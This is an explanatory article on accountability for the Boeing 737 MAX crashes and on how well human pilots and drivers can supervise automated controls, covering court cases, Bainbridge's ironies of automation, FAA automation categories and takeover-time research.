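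Each agency had possible reasons to favor one side. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing builds its aircraft. France, where Boeing's main competitor Airbus has its headquarters, had no comparable reason to protect Boeing, so the BEA's criticism of the crew is harder to dismiss. The BEA also accepted the Ethiopian bureau's analysis of MCAS, according to Flightradar24.

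### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over the system. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases was Air France flight 447. Public accounts of the crash had concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

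The MAX accidents would fit this pattern only if the pilots received more blame than their control over events justified, and if this reduced the blame on others. The official findings mostly do not fit. The Ethiopian bureau did not blame the Ethiopian crew, and KNKT listed nine factors, beginning with Boeing's assumptions and ending with the crew's difficulties. The NTSB and the BEA criticized the Ethiopian crew but still considered MCAS a cause.

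In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended the design of MCAS and stressed that pilots had procedures for countering it, FlightGlobal reports. According to AviationPros, Boeing officials also privately suggested to US pilot groups that the Ethiopian crew shared the blame. Boeing gave up this position in court in 2021.

In the months after an accident, regulators decide whether to keep an aircraft flying before investigators have published their findings. If officials blame the crew during that period, they may see less reason to ground the aircraft or change its design, and a fairer report several years later cannot undo those decisions.

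Elish's idea also describes how Boeing used pilots in the design. Boeing relied on them to absorb the effects of an MCAS failure but did not tell them that MCAS existed. This goes beyond what Elish had in mind, which was blame after an accident, because Boeing made these choices before any accident. But the choices created the conditions for that blame.

The concept can make any criticism of a pilot look like scapegoating, including criticism that could prevent another accident. A better test is whether the pilot had the information, time and controls to act differently. The Ethiopian captain could have reduced thrust, and the overspeed warning gave him a reason to do so, although the stick shaker gave him a reason not to. The Lion Air captain had much less information, because nobody had told him that extending the flaps would stop MCAS.

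### The criminal case against Boeing

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, over what two of its employees had told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. The charge did not cover the decision to use a single sensor, the "major" rating or the ten-second simulator result.

On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, agreeing to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* and later court records show how the case continued.

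| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2021 | The department files the charge and the agreement |
| 21 October 2022 | The trial court recognizes relatives of people killed in the crashes as crime victims |
| 26 January 2023 | Boeing pleads not guilty at a hearing the families had sought |
| 14 May 2024 | The department says Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud |
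| 24 July 2024 | Boeing and the department submit a plea agreement |
| 5 December 2024 | The court rejects the plea agreement |
| 29 May 2025 | The department and Boeing sign a non-prosecution agreement |
| 6 November 2025 | The court dismisses the charge |
| 31 March 2026 | An appeals court denies the families' petitions |

The department defended the 2025 agreement by pointing out that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant.

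Judge Reed O'Connor warned that the agreement would not ensure passengers' safety. But he found that case law did not allow him to refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government, ArcaMax reports.

The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to set aside. It also found that the Justice Department had properly consulted the families about the second agreement, and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. In May, the court declined to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear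 DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

O'Connor's 2022 order is the closest a US court came to linking Boeing's failure to inform the FAA with the deaths. The relatives counted as crime victims only if the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. O'Connor concluded that it had, and that the 346 people would not have died without it. He reasoned that the FAA would have required more training if it had known about the extended MCAS, and that pilots with that training could have prevented the crashes.

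This finding is important, but a judge made it to decide the relatives' legal status, and no jury tested it. The judge also assumed that training could make up for the design.

The Fifth Circuit wrote, as background, that pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS caused the crashes. It cited an earlier opinion and did not weigh the evidence itself. Its statement is a poor summary of what investigators found because it omits MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation.

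*Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that payments to the families from a $444.5 million fund under the 2025 agreement were due to begin in September 2026. The estate of each person killed receives an equal share, about $1.28 million. An earlier fund under the 2021 agreement contained $500 million.

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person US prosecutors tried over the MAX. They relied on messages he sent a colleague after a simulator session in November 2016. He wrote that MCAS was now active at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences tables.

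Prosecutors argued that Forkner had discovered the extension and then hidden it. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it, that his messages described a faulty simulator, and that the government was making him a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud.

The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner schemed to defraud Boeing's airline customers. It gave no reasons for acquitting him, so the verdict does not establish that he or Boeing told the FAA enough. Boeing had admitted in its own agreement with prosecutors that employees misled the FAA, but it did so to avoid a trial, and the admission did not bind Forkner.

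If Forkner's lawyers were right, Elish's idea applies to him better than to the pilots. He was the last person to handle the information about MCAS before it reached the FAA's training staff, but he had not designed the system, extended it or rated its failures. Still, his requests kept MCAS out of the material pilots received.

### The civil verdicts

Families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims sued Boeing in Chicago. In a November 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that was a proximate cause of the crash, and it agreed not to blame the pilots or anyone else. In exchange, all but two of the families gave up punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a loss.

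The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the deal in its *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021). The order limited trials to compensation, stopped the parties from gathering further evidence about liability, and dismissed the claims against the sensor's manufacturer and the company that wrote the MCAS software for Boeing.

Families gained certainty because they no longer had to prove fault. Boeing also agreed not to try to move overseas families' claims to their home countries, where damages would have been much lower. But the families lost the chance to question Boeing's executives under oath. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose grandniece Samya Stumo died in the crash, complained that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensation, according to AviationPros.

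Boeing settled nearly all the claims, mostly on confidential terms. Three juries have set damages:

| Victim | Verdict | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Shikha Garg | November 2025 | $28.45 million |
| Samya Stumo | May 2026 | $49.5 million |
| Michael Ryan | August 2026 | $29 million |

Fortune (2026) reports the Garg award, and CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) covers the most recent verdict. The Stumo award consisted of $21 million for what Stumo experienced on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief. These amounts measure the families' losses, not how badly Boeing behaved, so the larger award does not mean a jury found more fault.

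None of the three juries decided what Boeing should have told the FAA, airlines or pilots. The Stumo family had refused to sign the 2021 deal, but their trial was also limited to compensation because the court had dismissed their claims for punitive damages. Their lawyers plan to pursue those claims against Boeing executives and suppliers on appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026).

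A commercial lawsuit may address disclosure more directly. Subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian Air claim that Boeing misled them into a 737 MAX deal by overstating the aircraft's safety. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that in August 2026 they asked a federal judge to order a former Boeing executive to testify about what the company's leaders knew during development.

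### Air France flight 447

French courts considered whether companies had caused the deaths on flight 447 through negligence. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It hit the water about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots' actions were clearly a cause, because the aircraft could have kept flying at its existing thrust and pitch. But airlines had already reported icing of the same type of probe, so Airbus and Air France had reason to expect that crews would lose their airspeed readings at high altitude. The criminal case was about how the two companies had dealt with this known risk.

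A Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. It found that Airbus had been negligent in several ways, including by withholding information from airlines, and that Air France had been careless in how it gave its pilots a notice about the probes. But the judges found "no indisputable link of causality" between these failings and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), so they could not be certain that better information would have prevented it.

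On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the deaths. Airways reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026), so the convictions may not be final.

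The court held the companies responsible for leaving the crew unprepared for a foreseeable failure. The ruling reverses the pattern Elish had described in this accident. "Solely" is a legal conclusion and does not mean the pilots' inputs had no effect on the aircraft.

In September 2026, another French court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of a jet that Air Algérie had chartered, and fined it the maximum €225,000, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). French investigators had found that iced-up engine sensors gave false readings, which led the autothrottle to limit thrust until the aircraft stalled. The crew had not switched on the engines' ice protection.

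Prosecutors in the United States charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator, a charge they could have proved without showing that the deception caused a crash. French prosecutors had to show that negligence caused deaths, whether or not anyone had deceived a regulator. A company that openly told its regulator about an unrealistic demand on pilots could therefore be guilty of the French charge but not the American one.

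## Judging human supervision of other automated systems

Cars, power stations and chemical plants also have automatic controls that depend on a driver or operator to step in when the controls fail. The safety claim resembles the one Boeing made about MAX pilots, that the person will notice the fault and correct it in time.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained early on why this claim needs checking. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits, and observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the response to abnormal conditions. A more advanced control system may therefore depend more on its operator.

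Automation also weakens the abilities the operator will need. Physical skills fade without use, especially the feel for how far to move a control and when. Operators who have mostly watched the automation may overcorrect when they take over. They may then struggle to tell whether something is wrong with the process or they misjudged their own input. They also lack a picture of what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture.

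Monitoring is difficult too. Experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, anyone who has to check each decision as it happens has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

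The MAX crews were flying by hand when MCAS activated, so fading attention does not explain their difficulties. Their situation better fits Bainbridge's point about diagnosis, that an operator who has to act quickly must do so on minimal information, before there is time to check and think. Fading attention is closer to what happened on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, whose crew missed the falling airspeed.

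Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast a failure develops. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Her example of a very fast failure was a nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft", but the Lauda Air failure was just as fast.

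For failures that develop at intermediate speed, she suggested that drilled manual responses could "buy time". Operators would have to practice them often in a realistic simulator, and designers would have to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every kind. Boeing relied on the runaway stabilizer procedure as such a response, but pilots had not practiced it for the kind of intermittent movement MCAS caused.

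Later researchers have mostly supported Bainbridge. In a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch concluded that the problems Bainbridge described remained unresolved. He cited an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored its automation. But Bainbridge also cited a cockpit simulator study in which overall control was better with an autopilot when the task was complex.

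*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply, treats the variability of human behavior as an "indispensable asset". Bainbridge had likewise called people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 solved an unfamiliar problem with help from the ground, but took 55 minutes to do it. People can't use much of this ability when a design gives them only seconds to respond.

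### Five questions about a human supervisor

The aviation cases suggest five questions to ask about any claim that a person supervises an automated control system. A manufacturer should answer them separately for each important failure, because a person who handles one failure well may be unable to handle another.

| Question | Where the safeguard was weak |
|---|---|
| Is there a cue the person can perceive and distinguish from other signals? | Turkish Airlines flight 1951: idle thrust looked normal because the crew needed to slow down |
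| Is there enough time to notice, decide and act, and for the machine to respond? | Lauda Air flight 004: even a test pilot had only about four to six seconds |
| Does the person know enough to diagnose the fault? | Lion Air flight 610: nobody had told the crew that extending the flaps would stop MCAS |
| Is there a control that works in the conditions the failure creates? | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302: the crew could not trim by hand |
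| Have representative users succeeded in realistic tests? | MCAS: Boeing's simulator tests left out the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts |

The first four conditions must all hold on the same occasion. If each holds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. The crew of Qantas flight 72, for example, had enough time and a working switch, but no reason to use it.

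A cue can also come too late. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

### The FAA's four categories

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) defines a common vocabulary for what pilots have to do when a task is automatic. It classifies individual tasks because a term such as "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to base requirements on. One aircraft can combine tasks from several categories.

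| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps the pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible operating conditions | No | No |

With supervised automation, the pilot must recognize unwanted behavior and either limit its effects or take over, and the design must make this possible. With alternative automation, the pilot can ignore the task while the automation operates but must perform it in conditions the automation cannot handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot cannot intervene, so the automation must identify and carry out the right action every time.

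The original MCAS fits the supervised category best, because Boeing counted on pilots to notice and counteract unwanted movement. However, it met the category's conditions poorly. Pilots cannot knowingly monitor a function they do not know exists, and the Ethiopian crew had no effective way to trim once they had cut off the electric motor. If Boeing had needed to name a category for MCAS, it would have had more difficulty defending its decision to leave the system out of the manuals.

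The categories help state what a manufacturer expects of pilots, but they do not show whether pilots can do it. The FAA notes that pilots must predict the automation's behavior with "sufficient time to intervene if required", but it gives no number or test. It also describes the document as an initial step, to be refined with industry and other regulators.

### Designers, pilots and "teammates"

The FAA makes the manufacturer responsible for designing a system that is safe "for the expected pilot performance and behavior". The designer has to decide the pilot's role and ensure that a qualified pilot can fill it. The pilot is responsible for conducting the flight safely with the systems and conditions that actually exist, and the airline has to support the pilot.

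This division works only if the manufacturer's expectations are realistic. Boeing could have said that it designed MCAS for expected pilot behavior, because it expected pilots to respond within four seconds. The FAA acknowledges that designers struggle to anticipate the variety of pilots and conditions, and that traditional methods of assessing failures ignore the range of pilot behavior.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA also advises against describing automation with words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because they can give people a false idea of what a system can do. The roadmap explains that when automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer. Calling the automation a colleague obscures this, because it suggests that the machine could be responsible. In the FAA's example, artificial intelligence (AI) can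 perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot.

Automation also fails differently from people. A first officer overruled 20 times by the captain would ask what was wrong, but MCAS gave the same kind of command at least 26 times on Lion Air flight 610. A pilot who thinks of automation as a colleague may expect it to notice such a conflict. Clear responsibility also makes it harder to turn the pilot into a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

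Most of this applies whether or not the software uses AI. The FAA wants engineers to treat problems between people and automation as human factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. One such risk is that a system that learned its task from data is difficult to explain, while conventional safety methods assume that the designer can explain every aspect of it. A manufacturer that cannot explain how its system might fail will also have trouble teaching pilots to diagnose the failure.

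### The time available and the time needed

Lance Sherry and Jomana Bashatah of George Mason University have proposed a way to answer the question about time. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (2025), compare two intervals that start with the same triggering event:

- The available time window ends when the hazardous event occurs, such as a collision.
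- The time on procedure ends when the person has averted it. It includes detecting the problem, reacting and waiting for the machine to respond, for example while a car brakes.

The machine can take longer to respond than the person, as could happen when a MAX pilot used electric trim to reverse a full MCAS command.

The time available to intervene and the time a driver needs both vary from one occasion to the next, so comparing averages can mislead. For example, drivers may have 10 seconds on average and need 7, but some interventions will still fail if the available time sometimes drops to 6 seconds or a driver sometimes needs 11.

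Sherry and Bashatah applied the method to 48 road vehicle accidents, 35 of which had usable data. Ten of those were rear-end collisions. In three, the driver could have avoided the crash by braking harder. In the other seven, the car would have had to slow down at more than 0.7 g (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity), which they treated as impossible, so a more attentive driver would not have helped after the hazard appeared.

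The sample is small and excludes some accidents because the driver never intervened. Times from the remaining cases therefore provide little evidence about drivers who fail to respond at all. In one example, the active automation was a forward collision warning, so the results are not limited to cars that steer and brake by themselves. The results are better evidence that some interventions are physically impossible than of how often this happens in automated driving.

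The two researchers propose that, for certification, a manufacturer identify each hazard, establish the shortest, most common and longest times available to respond, and show that operators can finish the procedure in time with a margin. They would accept a failure rate below 0.1 percent. This is much stricter than current practice, but crashes in the earlier sensor-fault example would still be ten times too frequent.

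Confirming such a rate by testing would take about 3,000 operators, all of whom would have to succeed. Sherry and Bashatah instead suggest simulating the procedure many times on a computer. The time for each step would depend on how visible and clear its cue is and how often people perform the step. They also tried using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn a user manual into steps for the simulation, but the steps lacked the trigger that tells the operator when to take over, which they considered the most important part. Any error in the times that designers assume carries over into the simulation's results, so the simulation still needs checking against real people.

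### How long drivers take to take over

Engineers classify automated driving by what the driver must do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible throughout. At Level 3, drivers may do something else in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but must take over when the car alerts them. Level 2 resembles the FAA's supervised category. Level 3 is closer to alternative automation, but the driver may have only seconds to resume driving.

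Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A substantial share of drivers also take much longer than average, so a warning based on the average would leave the slowest drivers too little time.

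The distance a vehicle travels during these times depends on its speed. Since 2022, a United Nations regulation has allowed some Level 3 systems to operate at up to 130 km/h, or 36.1 meters per second.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | Average takeover time | 98 meters |
| 4 seconds | Usual response time in aircraft certification | 144 meters |
| 7 seconds | Warning in many takeover experiments | 253 meters |
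| 10 seconds | Warning that Mercedes-Benz gives | 361 meters |
| 19.79 seconds | Longest average in any one study | 715 meters |

Suppose a car traveling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) signals the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, which is then 253 meters away. Braking at 0.7 g, the car needs about 95 meters to stop, so the driver must start braking at full strength within (253 − 95) ÷ 36.1 = 4.4 seconds. With a ten-second warning, the limit is 7.4 seconds. An average driver would meet either limit, but the slowest drivers would miss both and hit the obstacle unless they could steer around it or the car braked by itself.

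Starting to respond is also different from completing the maneuver. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied the "takeover buffer", the time left after a driver takes over. In a simulator, 57 drivers traveled at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would reach a crash scene, three beeps and a message signaled them to take over. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and versions of the memory task.

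Safety and comfort were best when drivers had a buffer of about five to six seconds left after taking over. In an experiment with a fixed seven-second warning, only drivers who took over within about two seconds had that much time. These drivers may also have been more skilled, so the experiment cannot fully separate the benefit of a longer buffer from the benefit of being quick to take over. The study proposes that a car predict how long its driver will need and add the buffer to that time. For an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, this gives a warning of about eight or nine seconds.

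The harder memory tasks reduced the smallest margin before a collision, but did not significantly change whether drivers felt they had enough time. Drivers' opinions are therefore a poor test of whether a warning is long enough. A warning can also be too long, because drivers may treat it as a false alarm and stop paying attention.

Some cars give drivers far less warning than these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their steering automation could not handle. One alerted the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Few drivers could respond in time, so most would have to notice the problem before the alert.

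### Where pilots and drivers differ

Airline pilots have several advantages over most drivers as supervisors of automation. Airlines select them, train them on a particular aircraft and test them regularly, and a second pilot can notice a mistake or share the work. Pilots also often have more time, since a cruising airliner is usually far from the nearest obstacle, while a car may be seconds from one. If trained pairs of pilots can fail to diagnose a fault even with several minutes to do it, a manufacturer needs strong evidence before relying on one untrained driver to diagnose a fault in ten seconds.

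But drivers often have an easier task. A driver who sees stopped traffic ahead needs to brake or steer, and does not have to work out which sensor has failed. A car can also stop, whereas Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that people cannot simply shut down. The United Nations regulation allows speeds up to 130 km/h only if the car can change lanes on its own while bringing itself to a safer state. This reduces the harm when a driver fails to respond, and the original MCAS had no equivalent for pilots.

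Supervising automation may also require skills that driving tests do not cover. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams. They sat in the back of a car at a dummy steering wheel, with a screen in place of the windshield, while a hidden driver controlled the car. Although told they did not have to watch the road while the simulated Level 3 system was active, the assessors generally stayed attentive and ready to intervene.

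This is encouraging about experts during a short session but is weak evidence about ordinary drivers on their hundredth trip, for the same reason that a test pilot is a poor substitute for a line pilot. The assessors also knew the experiment was about taking control.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite other road studies with mixed results. Drivers responded faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. But in one study they took at least 15 seconds after a takeover to return to their normal pattern of watching the road, so a driver may have control of the car before fully understanding the traffic around it. Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

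### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. This would remove one of the advantages pilots have over drivers, a second person on duty. The proposal depends on the autopilot staying engaged and on the pilot waking the other if the work becomes too much.

After a research project that included surveys, interviews and simulator experiments, EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, it could not sufficiently show that this arrangement is as safe as flying with two pilots. It named five problems: detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and physical needs such as using the toilet.

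Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in the project's risk assessment, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite a simulation study in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's incapacitation. They also judge that existing sensors cannot match a human colleague at detecting this, especially if a pilot is only partly incapacitated. A camera can detect closed eyes, but a colleague can also notice an illogical action and ask about it.

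A second pilot who has just been woken cannot immediately work as a full member of the crew, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. People also judge their own recovery poorly. In the experiments, most participants had trouble following a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. Crews also found it difficult to work together again after an interrupted rest. One pilot who was alone during a medical emergency initially made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

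Some results favored the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. But they were also bored throughout, which is a concern because they would be alone for four or five times Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring. The experiment on sleep and boredom had few participants, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. The study therefore leaves open whether a future cockpit could make it safe for one pilot to fly alone while the other rests.

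EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a safeguard, which the FAA had not done with MCAS. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. The agency first wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights that "smart cockpit" technology, such as monitoring pilots' alertness, improves safety. According to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, the agency originally aimed to decide in 2027.
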